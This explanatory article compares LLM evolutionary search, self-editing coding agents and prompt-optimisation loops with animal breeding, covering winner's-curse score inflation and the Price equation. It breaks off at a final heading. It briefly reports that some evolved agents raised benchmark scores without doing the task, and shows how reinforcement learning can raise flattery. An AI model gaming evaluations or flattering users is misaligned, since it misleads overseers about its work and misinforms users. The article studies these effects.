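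Low heritability may explain why choosing better parents didn't help. Li traced the terms in the formulas and found that useful ones survived only weakly from one generation to the next.

PTB-Search, the method in the last row, also relies on recombination, but a conventional statistical program does the recombining. The program collects the terms from 100 fresh formulas written by the language model, adds some standard mathematical terms, and searches for the set of up to six terms that best fits the data. If one formula contains a correct sine term and another a correct squared term, the program can use both. PTB-Search solved 50 problems with both sources of terms, compared with 36 using only the language model's terms and 35 using only the standard ones. On a second set of problems, though, the standard terms alone did as well as the combination, solving 24 problems against 23.

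Repeating the process didn't help either. The number of solved problems fell from 50 to 47, then rose to 51 and stayed there for three generations. In a version with fewer safeguards, it fell from 50 to 38.

#### How far the result applies

Formulas are unusually easy to recombine because a program can add their terms together. Li therefore also tested programs for bin packing, which have to put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as the items arrive. On easy problems, no evolutionary method was significantly better than fresh attempts. On harder ones, the methods differed:

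| Method | Share of model calls | Better than fresh attempts | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting selected parents | 100% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Evolution with a separately stored population | 100% | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Asking the model to combine two parents | 25% | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Asking the model to combine parents was the worst method for equations but the best one for programs. Nine comparisons with one model are too few to settle which method is best for programs, but they do show that the equation result doesn't apply to every task. AlphaEvolve also stores a varied population, so it has more in common with the second method than with simply rewriting parents.

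*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve is a similar open system, used because AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available. Each method could spend $20 per problem on model calls. The first simple method, which made only fresh attempts, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs, did so on six. It was almost evolution without selection, because it required the earlier programs to run but ignored their scores.

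The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have affected individual results. AlphaEvolve was also far ahead on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. A long search may help on some problems in ways that a $20 comparison can't show.

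#### A limit set by the problem

Several methods often reached the same score and stopped there. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the previous bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the one made on the original version.

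This resembles the lower limit that the low-oil maize reached. If different search methods stop at the same score, a developer should suspect how the problem is formulated before suspecting a loss of variation.

ShinkaEvolve found its best published arrangement of circles in a square in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A system can therefore appear to search better than its rivals because its developers put more expert knowledge in the prompt.

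#### Ordinary mutation of model-written programs

Selection can still improve on a model's first attempts when another process supplies the variation. Dyachenko (2026), in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2*, used a small language model to write starting programs for visual puzzles. A conventional genetic algorithm then mutated and recombined the programs without using the model again. It kept two populations of 4,000 programs for up to 200 generations, so it could test about 1.6 million programs per puzzle.

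The model's own programs solved two of 60 puzzles. Evolution solved four more, after 22 to 80 generations. The genetic algorithm solved none when it started from random programs, although Dyachenko changed the settings during those tests and doesn't treat them as a proper control. The model probably provided a good starting point, and random changes took so little compute that selection could then run for many generations. But the method required a special programming language in which every mutation produces a program that runs.

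### When earlier attempts mislead the model

Evolutionary search can also produce worse results than ordinary attempts without evolution. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to improve software that arranges components on computer chips. They scored the software by estimated wire length, where lower is better. They compared the best of 16 ordinary attempts with the best of 16 from ShinkaEvolve and from OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve.

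Both evolutionary systems did worse on average than the ordinary model, which beat OpenEvolve on 9 of 16 chips and ShinkaEvolve on 11. ShinkaEvolve produced no valid result for five chips. But OpenEvolve's wires were 25% longer than the ordinary model's on one chip and 23% shorter on another. Sixteen attempts also give evolution little time to accumulate improvements.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the search stalled because each new prompt contained programs that the model had written earlier. If those programs depended on a false idea about chip design, the model was likely to repeat it. In a separate test, the researchers removed detailed information about the task from the prompt, and the results got worse. This fits their explanation, since a model that lacks specialist knowledge is less able to recognise a bad idea, but it doesn't prove that the earlier programs caused the search to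 stall.

#### Retraining the source of variation

Their remedy, PCPO, trains the model at every step on new programs it writes and their scores. At intervals, it also trains the model on a selection of the best stored programs. The system removes near-duplicates from the store and favours programs that differ from the model's recent ones, because training repeatedly on similar high-scoring programs could reduce variety further.

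After training on four chips, the model produced the best result in the comparison on all 16. It also beat a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the stored population, on every chip. Lu and colleagues then tested the methods on four programs for graphics processors. Their results give these average speed-ups over standard code:

| Method | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no evolution | 5.9× |
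| ShinkaEvolve | 5.9× |
| OpenEvolve | 6.0× |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.4× |
| PCPO | 8.3× |
| GPT-5.5, no evolution | 8.3× |

In breeding terms, PCPO changes which mutations are likely to occur. X-rays can give a breeder more mutations, but they can't raise the proportion that are useful.

GPT-5.5, the stronger model in the last row, did equally well on average without retraining or evolution. On the chips, it improved on human settings by 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for PCPO. Retraining may have mainly given a small model knowledge that a stronger one already had. That would still be valuable to a developer who wants to use a cheap model many times, but these results don't show that PCPO would get the strongest models past a plateau.

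#### Changing the search at a plateau

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model's instructions but leaves the model itself unchanged. It compares high-scoring and low-scoring programs to find features that might explain the difference, such as a particular way of refining a solution. It then prompts the model to add or remove these features in new programs, while reserving some attempts for random exploration.

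If the best score stops improving for a set number of generations, the system looks for features that the top programs share, tells the model to avoid them, and increases random exploration. The reason is that if every good program has the same feature, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether that feature is useful.

The researchers tested ExpEvolve on 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. They mainly compared it with the simple method from Gideoni and colleagues, which shows the model random earlier programs. With 20 generations of 10 programs, ExpEvolve had a better average on ten problems and tied on the other. With 10 generations of 20 programs, it had a better average on eight and tied on three. On the sphere problem, for example, ExpEvolve averaged 526 and the simple method averaged 413 with generations of 10, but both reached 582 with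 generations of 20.

Chen and colleagues also gave the simple method a written summary of what had worked so far. This helped early in the search, but the gains then slowed while ExpEvolve kept improving. Directing the model's experiments therefore seems to have helped more than summarizing past results for it.

These comparisons test ExpEvolve as a whole, so it is less clear how much its response to plateaus contributed. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, 92 programs written under instructions about particular features produced six new best scores, a slightly higher rate than the other 108 programs, which produced five. The researchers report that ExpEvolve needed 1.7 to 26.2 times fewer evaluations on four of the problems, but elsewhere they give the improvement as up to five times.

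### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the systems described so far, one program writes another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead evolves coding agents that edit their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on programming tasks.

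An agent here is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The language model stays fixed, but the code can change. DGM starts with one simple agent and keeps every descendant that still works and can edit code. In each round, it chooses a parent. The parent reads a record of its own results, then proposes and implements an improvement. DGM then runs the new agent on the test.

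DGM favours parents that have high scores and few children. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the agent's score as a fraction, c is its number of children, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 50% and has no children is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that scores 20%. After the better agent has had nine children, they are about equally likely. This makes it harder for one successful lineage to take over, as often happens in PBT.

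Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents' improvements included better editing tools and ways of checking their work. Some evolved agents have raised their scores without doing the task, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that such systems are vulnerable to this when the evaluation stays fixed.

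#### Are the changes directed?

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses DGM's published records to test whether agents that study their failures make changes that fix them. DGM usually shows the system one randomly chosen failure before each change. If that failure guides the change, the new agent should fix it more often than it fixes the parent's other failures. Geneticists once used a similar idea to test whether bacteria mutate in response to a threat.

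Across 145 changes, the new agents fixed the failure in question 12 times, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. The test would probably have detected a clear advantage, but it doesn't show that the feedback was useless. DGM prompts for general improvements, and the test would not detect a benefit that applied equally to all failures.

Most changes achieved little. Of the 58 or so tasks attempted by the agents both before and after a change, a typical change fixed about seven and broke about six. On SWE-bench, the average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. To test whether selection could produce the observed improvement from such changes, He simulated DGM with changes that had no effect on average. The best score typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. The simulation took its spread of effects from the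 same records, so the match isn't independent evidence, but it shows that selection among undirected changes could have produced the improvement.

Selecting parents was enough partly because the agents passed on their advantages. When a parent scored 10 points above average, its offspring scored about 6.5 points above average. In Li's equations, useful terms were much less likely to survive. This difference in heritability may explain why selecting parents worked for the agents but not for the equations.

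#### What the comparisons separate

Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the best SWE-bench score reached only 39%. In the other, the system kept no archive and always changed the latest working agent, and the best score was 23%. They concluded that both self-improvement and the archive were essential.

The second version resembles an unselected control line, because a new agent replaced its parent even if it scored lower. Its failure to improve shows that selection mattered, but not that DGM needed an archive of many agents. Keeping only the best agent so far would have tested that more directly.

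In the other comparison, an agent that improves its own editing ability might produce better and better offspring. He found no sign that higher-scoring agents made more beneficial changes, but he did find that agents that edited themselves produced working offspring more often. Breeders likewise distinguish an animal's fertility from the quality of its offspring. The advantage of self-editing in these runs may have come from producing more candidates for selection.

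### Judging a parent by its descendants

DGM assumes that high-scoring agents produce high-scoring descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best scores among their descendants. The correlation was weak in DGM and in SICA, an earlier self-improving agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore scores an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the clade has passed divided by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants have passed 110 of 300, while agent B has passed 24 of 60 and its descendants have passed 150 of 300. A's own score is higher, at 50% compared with B's 40%. But HGM would usually choose B as the next parent, because B's clade has passed 48% of its tasks and A's only 39%. The choice is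 partly random, so agents with little data can also be chosen.

The researchers removed the results most closely related to the best descendant before calculating HGM's correlation, since otherwise the method would partly be predicting a score it already knew. Giving more weight to estimates based on more tests, they found these correlations:

| Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
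|---|---|---|
| Agent's score in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's score in DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade's results in HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without the weighting, HGM's advantage was much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for DGM) but larger on Polyglot.

These weak correlations are consistent with the strong inheritance reported by He, which concerned an agent's immediate offspring. An agent's best descendant may come many changes later, and how good it is also depends on how often the system selected the lineage to continue.

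An agent's own score might predict so poorly for two reasons. Some changes might raise the score while making the agent harder to improve. The score might also be noisy, in which case a clade gives a better estimate because it contains more tests. The correlations are consistent with either explanation, and both may be true.

Dairy breeders judge bulls by their daughters for the second reason. A bull's daughters mainly show what he passed on, but a clade's results also reflect changes that later agents made to themselves. HGM also tests promising agents more often, so the best descendants count for more.

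Better parent selection seems to have led to better agents, although the differences were modest. Wang and colleagues gave each system 800 test attempts and the same starting agent:

| System | SWE-bench score | Computing time (hours) | Polyglot score | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
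| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

This version of SWE-bench had only 60 tasks, so HGM's lead over DGM is just two tasks, which could easily be luck. The time saving is larger, but it comes partly from running tests and changes in parallel and being able to stop testing a poor agent early, as well as from choosing better parents.

A longer run used all 500 tasks in the benchmark and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent from that run also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that were not used for selection, so at least some of the gain carried over to new problems.

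A new agent has no descendants to judge it by. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) proposes estimating the value of a change from the edited code and information about the parent, before running the new agent. Genomic selection similarly estimates the breeding value of young dairy bulls before they have offspring.

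## Self-improvement on small test sets: gains that are partly luck

Luck may explain HGM's narrow lead over DGM, and it affects every round of a search that keeps whichever candidate scores best on a small test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much of the apparent progress luck can explain.

In their loop, a language model answers questions using a short written instruction. Each round, the model receives the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a fixed set of questions, called the selection set. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

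Hu and Tang used small Qwen models on three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they require (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, they set aside 600 questions that never influenced the loop to estimate how good each instruction really was.

### Reliability as heritability

With 16 questions, each answer is worth 6.25 points. Two equally good instructions will often differ by an answer or two by chance, and selection will keep the one that scored higher.

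Suppose that the true effects of the four rewrites have a standard deviation of s, and that the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of e. The measured effects then have a variance of s² + e², and the share that reflects real differences is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

This share is the reliability of the score, and it plays the role of heritability, h². As with copied networks in PBT, the winner keeps its real advantage but not the part of its lead that came from luck. By the breeder's equation, a winner that scores S points above the average of the four rewrites is really better than that average by h²S.

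The highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If s is 3 points and e is 6, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7 points, and the reliability is 9/45, or 0.2. The winner therefore scores, on average, 6.9 points above the average rewrite, of which 1.4 points are a true difference and 5.5 are luck.

More questions reduce the luck, while more candidates increase it:

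| Questions | Rewrites | Reliability | Measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.2 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The measured gains of the four rewrites also share an error, because the system compares them all with the same current instruction. If that instruction scored low on the selection set by chance, every rewrite's gain looks larger than it is. On fresh questions this error averages out to zero. The error doesn't affect which rewrite wins, but it can affect whether the winner replaces the current instruction.

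Greedy acceptance adds further bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 6 points and its score has an error of 6 points. It will still outscore the current instruction about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear about 3 points better.

Hu and Tang checked the theory by choosing winners on one part of the held-out questions and rescoring them on the rest. With 16 questions, a winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across all the test sizes, the bell-curve formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The formula's inputs came from the same data, so the result supports the form of the theory more than its ability to forecast.

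### Large scores and small gains

The first rewrite often helped on TREC, where the starting instruction was a single vague sentence. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model for the rewrites made little difference. In DGM, by contrast, the changes coding agents made to themselves were slightly beneficial on average.

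Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses they had fixed in advance. Each loop ran for 20 rounds and reused the same selection set throughout. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight repeats, in percentage points. "Inflation" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy:

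| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

In the Banking77 loops with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set reduced inflation in every setting, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. It also led to better instructions on TREC, but to no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

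Developers often start from an instruction that already works fairly well, which leaves less room for real gains. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 questions, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 questions, the selection score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. They added half of the repeats after seeing the first results, so the significance tests are only exploratory, but both halves showed a similar pattern.

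#### Two prompt optimisers

The problem also affects established tools for improving prompts. GEPA evolves a pool of instructions by having a language model study their failures. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and searches for the best one. Both choose the final instruction by its score on a validation set, which serves as their selection set. "Overstatement" here is the gain on that set minus the gain on held-out questions:

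| Optimiser and task | Questions | Apparent gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
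| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them. The figures also show that a small validation set can distort the measured gain without reducing the real one. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 questions, probably because the same budget then allowed only 9 candidates instead of 91. A breeder with a fixed number of measurements must also choose between testing more animals and testing each one better. MIPROv2, by contrast, chose from nearly the same list of instructions with either set size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

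Other studies of prompt optimisation have found smaller gaps. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. Three of the 12 prompts that had apparently improved did worse on the new questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks, yet the chosen prompt raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the validation tasks was larger, but much of it carried over to the new tasks.

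Hu and Tang tested only instructions, but agents show a similar gap. *DarwinX* (2026) describes an agent whose harness, the code and prompts around its language model, evolved until it scored 100% on the subset of tasks used for screening. It solved 68.3% of 41 other tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, evolved harnesses for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a set of 89 command-line tasks. The average score was 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five rounds succeeded. The best single harness averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from having several attempts at each task. Evolution did better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, it beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% with the same budget.

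### Drifting down while the score goes up

Inflated scores could also make a loop's instructions steadily worse. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points and the system draws 16 fresh questions each round. With the error of 6 points used earlier, and ignoring any shared error, at least one of four rewrites will appear better in 69% of rounds. Accuracy then falls by an average of 2.8 points per round, even though every accepted rewrite scored higher than the instruction it replaced. With 256 questions, the system would accept a rewrite in only about 1.5% of rounds. Testing 16 rewrites instead of four makes the decline faster, because at least one is almost certain to score higher by chance.

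This follows mathematically from the assumptions, but evidence for it in complete runs is mixed. In Hu and Tang's early experiments, Banking77 loops with 16 questions lost 5.4 points, but with only three repeats the loss was not statistically significant. In the main study, the average loss was 0.6 points, and only four of eight loops got worse. The evidence was stronger for single decisions on fresh questions, where greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision.

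In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) did observe a decline. A separate language model proposed edits to the instructions of small Qwen models when no large improvement was available, and the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. In a later check, 72 to 100% of these edits proved useless or harmful. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, while the largest lost nothing. Shawn also made the models' answers partly random, so the same instruction could score differently each time. This may have made it easier for later edits to beat a lucky instruction than it was in Hu and Tang's loops.

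### When a lucky instruction blocks better ones

If the loop reuses its questions, an instruction that scored well by luck keeps that score. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% needs 13 to replace it, and has only a 13% chance of getting them if its luck is independent. If the current instruction had got 10 right, the chance would be 49%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Breeders mostly avoid it because they take new measurements of each generation, and offspring don't inherit a parent's lucky score.

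Lock-in may be weaker than this example suggests, because the rewrites are tested on the same 16 questions. If those questions happen to suit the current instruction's general approach, a similar rewrite may benefit too.

Several of Hu and Tang's results fit lock-in. With 16 questions, inflation relative to the starting instruction rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. Rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 expected on fresh questions. This smaller overstatement would be expected if the rewrites had to beat scores that luck had already raised.

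It is less clear that lock-in makes the loop miss any real improvements. In the early experiments where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions, 16% of late rewrites seemed better than the current instruction, but only 1.7% beat it on the selection set. Most of the apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out scores, so they may not have been real.

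Drawing new questions every round should prevent lock-in. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the loops accepted about twice as many rewrites, but the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With only three repeats, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that lock-in could protect a loop from harmful rewrites as well as block good ones. Neither experiment isolated lock-in as the cause. A developer therefore can't tell from a plateau in the selection score whether the model has run out of useful rewrites or the current instruction is hard to beat.

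### Stricter acceptance rules

If luck often makes harmful rewrites look good, an obvious remedy is to demand a larger measured gain. For a single decision with independent errors, the best threshold is

−μe² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points, the earlier values of s and e give a threshold of 16 points with 16 questions, but only 1 point with 256. Greedy acceptance, with its threshold of zero, is best only if the average rewrite has no effect.

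Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules in complete runs with 16 questions, and none of them improved on greedy acceptance overall:

- A rule based on this theory, with μ and s estimated from earlier runs, ended 2.1 points behind on average.
- Choosing the winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind.
- A conventional significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on TREC with the smaller and larger model.

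The first two differences could be due to chance. Even so, the results are disappointing, because the theory-based rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision on fresh questions. It did so mainly by accepting 8% of winners instead of 44%, and about half of those it accepted were still harmful. In a complete run, rejecting so many rewrites can also miss the large early gains. If lock-in already makes greedy acceptance more selective, a stricter rule helps less.

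Shawn's results are more favourable to strict rules. PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new instruction gets a question right, and halves it when only the old one does. It accepts the new instruction when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight more wins than losses. A set of 16 questions will rarely provide that margin, but Shawn used 40.

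In one test, Shawn gave the model a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE accepted only this improvement, while 30 to 42% of the edits accepted greedily were useless or harmful. With the largest model, PACE gained about 74 points in every run, whereas greedy acceptance averaged 54 and varied widely. But when Shawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained all 18. Strict tests evidently work well when real improvements are large and rare, but Hu and Tang's loops often had to build up smaller ones.

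Simple safeguards involve the same trade-off. *ScienceClaw* (2026) analyses a change that has no real effect, tested on two tasks. If noise raises the score on each task 20% of the time and lowers it 20% of the time, a rule that accepts any net improvement will accept the change 28% of the time. Requiring both tasks to improve reduces this to 4%, but also rejects a useful change that helps on only one of them.

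Strict rules may also work better with evidence from outside the loop. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studies self-improving models for controlling robots and similar systems. Its sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses, but the same test accepted some of the losses when it used scores from the loop's own judge.

### Larger tests and untouched questions

Reusing a test set matters much less when the set is large. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model improve a program that predicts forest types, over 200 rounds with 2,000 test examples. Greedy acceptance made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, about 19% of the total, but overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. Their method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence as the search continues, and the model learns only whether a change passed, not its score. REUSE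 made no false promotions, but its final gain was almost the same as that of greedy acceptance, at 7.02 points compared with 7.04.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting when AI agents repeatedly used validation sets of 5,000 or more examples. The agents did about as well when the only feedback was whether each new model had beaten the best so far. Other agents could largely reproduce their results from descriptions of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which are too short to contain much about individual test questions.

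The large inflation that Hu and Tang found is compatible with Bertran and colleagues' results. For an agent that tries 50 models and improves on its best seven times, their formula limits the gap between test score and true accuracy to 4.7 points with 5,000 examples. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with 16 it would be about 83 points, too loose to rule out large inflation.

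A developer without a large selection set can still measure the final result separately. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It takes the shortlist of prompts left after a search and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In tests with 11 models, reporting the highest score gave results that were on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value. For prompts found by random search on mathematics questions, the highest score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN. This comparison favours SIREN, though, because the reference value is based on SIREN's own way of weighting prompts.

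Hu and Tang tested a simpler check, which scores only the starting instruction and the current one on questions the loop has never used. Unlike the control flies in the wind tunnel, a stored instruction can't deteriorate, so it remains a fair baseline. They compared this audit with two estimates that need no extra questions, in 151 runs with a selection set of 16:

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
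|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, reduced according to reliability | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 untouched questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Multiplying each gain by an estimate of its reliability nearly removes the average bias, but it corrects too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks. The audit has no such bias, and with 64 questions it takes only a tenth as much compute as scoring the loop's candidates. But its typical error is about as large as the average real gain in these runs, which was 6.2 points. To detect gains of a few points reliably, a developer would need a few hundred unused questions. The developer also could not use the audit to choose between instructions, because that would make it another selection set.

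## Reinforcement learning: traits that change without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, whereas an instruction search leaves it as it was. It works as a form of selection even with only one model, because the population is all the answers the model might give, each with its own probability. The model produces several answers to a question, an automated grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model then draws its next answers from the changed probabilities.

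A model's possible answers differ from a population of models. In PBT, a copied network inherits its parent's weights and then keeps changing as it trains. An answer has no parent and its text is fixed, so an update changes only its probability. The answers also depend on one another, because a single set of weights produces all of them. Selecting one cow for breeding doesn't alter the genes of the other cows in the herd, but an update that favours one flattering answer may make the model more flattering on new questions.

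Most of the variation comes from the model's earlier training. If the model almost never produces a certain kind of answer, the grader can't reward it. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of models trained to reason, finds that reinforcement learning works partly by choosing among strategies the models had already learned from text, and that improving those strategies sometimes contributes less to the gain than choosing among them.

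Describing exactly how a single model's answers change requires almost no assumptions, but describing selection among whole models requires more. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) has to assume that models vary, pass on their traits and succeed at different rates.

### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let p be the probability of an answer before an update and p′ its probability afterwards. Let s be the amount of some trait in the answer, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is T = Σps.

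The ratio ω = p′/p measures how much more likely the answer has become. Since the new probabilities add up to 1, the average of ω is also 1. If the trait score of an answer can itself change by an amount Δs, then

ΔT = Σp′(s + Δs) − Σps

ΔT = (Σpωs − Σps) + ΣpωΔs

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The second line replaces p′ with pω. The part in brackets is the average of ωs minus the average of s, which equals the covariance of ω and s because the average of ω is 1.

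The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The transmission term, E[ωΔs], covers changes in the members themselves.

In breeding, ω is an animal's number of offspring relative to the average, and the selection term is the selection differential, as *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) notes. In the first breeding example, the parents were 14 points above average and their offspring only 4.2, so the selection term is +14 and the transmission term is −9.8. The breeder's equation predicts this loss from the heritability, while the Price equation only describes it. The Price equation is therefore always true, but it can't forecast anything on its own.

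Transmission can matter a lot when models learn from other models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a trait through three lineages of language models and reports that the share of answers showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. But for a fixed property of a text, Δs is zero, so the selection term accounts for the whole change.

### An example with four answers

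Suppose a model can give four answers to a question. The grader rewards correct answers and ignores flattery:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Flattery | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Correct, plain | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Wrong, flattering | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 24% |

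The update raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. It also raises the share of flattering answers from 60% to 64%, because 80% of the correct answers are flattering but only 40% of the wrong ones are. The covariance gives the same 4-point increase: (0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) − 0.6 = 0.04.

If later updates follow the same pattern, flattery will rise until every answer is correct, then level off at 80%. The answers will still differ in flattery, but they will all earn the same reward, so there will be no selection differential.

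A real update might not treat the two correct answers equally. Suppose the values of ω, from top to bottom, are 1.25, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.73. Accuracy again rises to 60%, but flattery rises to 68%, twice the previous gain. The weights behind the flattering answers overlap, so rewarding one helps the other. A developer who knew only the rewards and the starting probabilities could not tell these two cases apart.

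### Hitchhiking traits in small models

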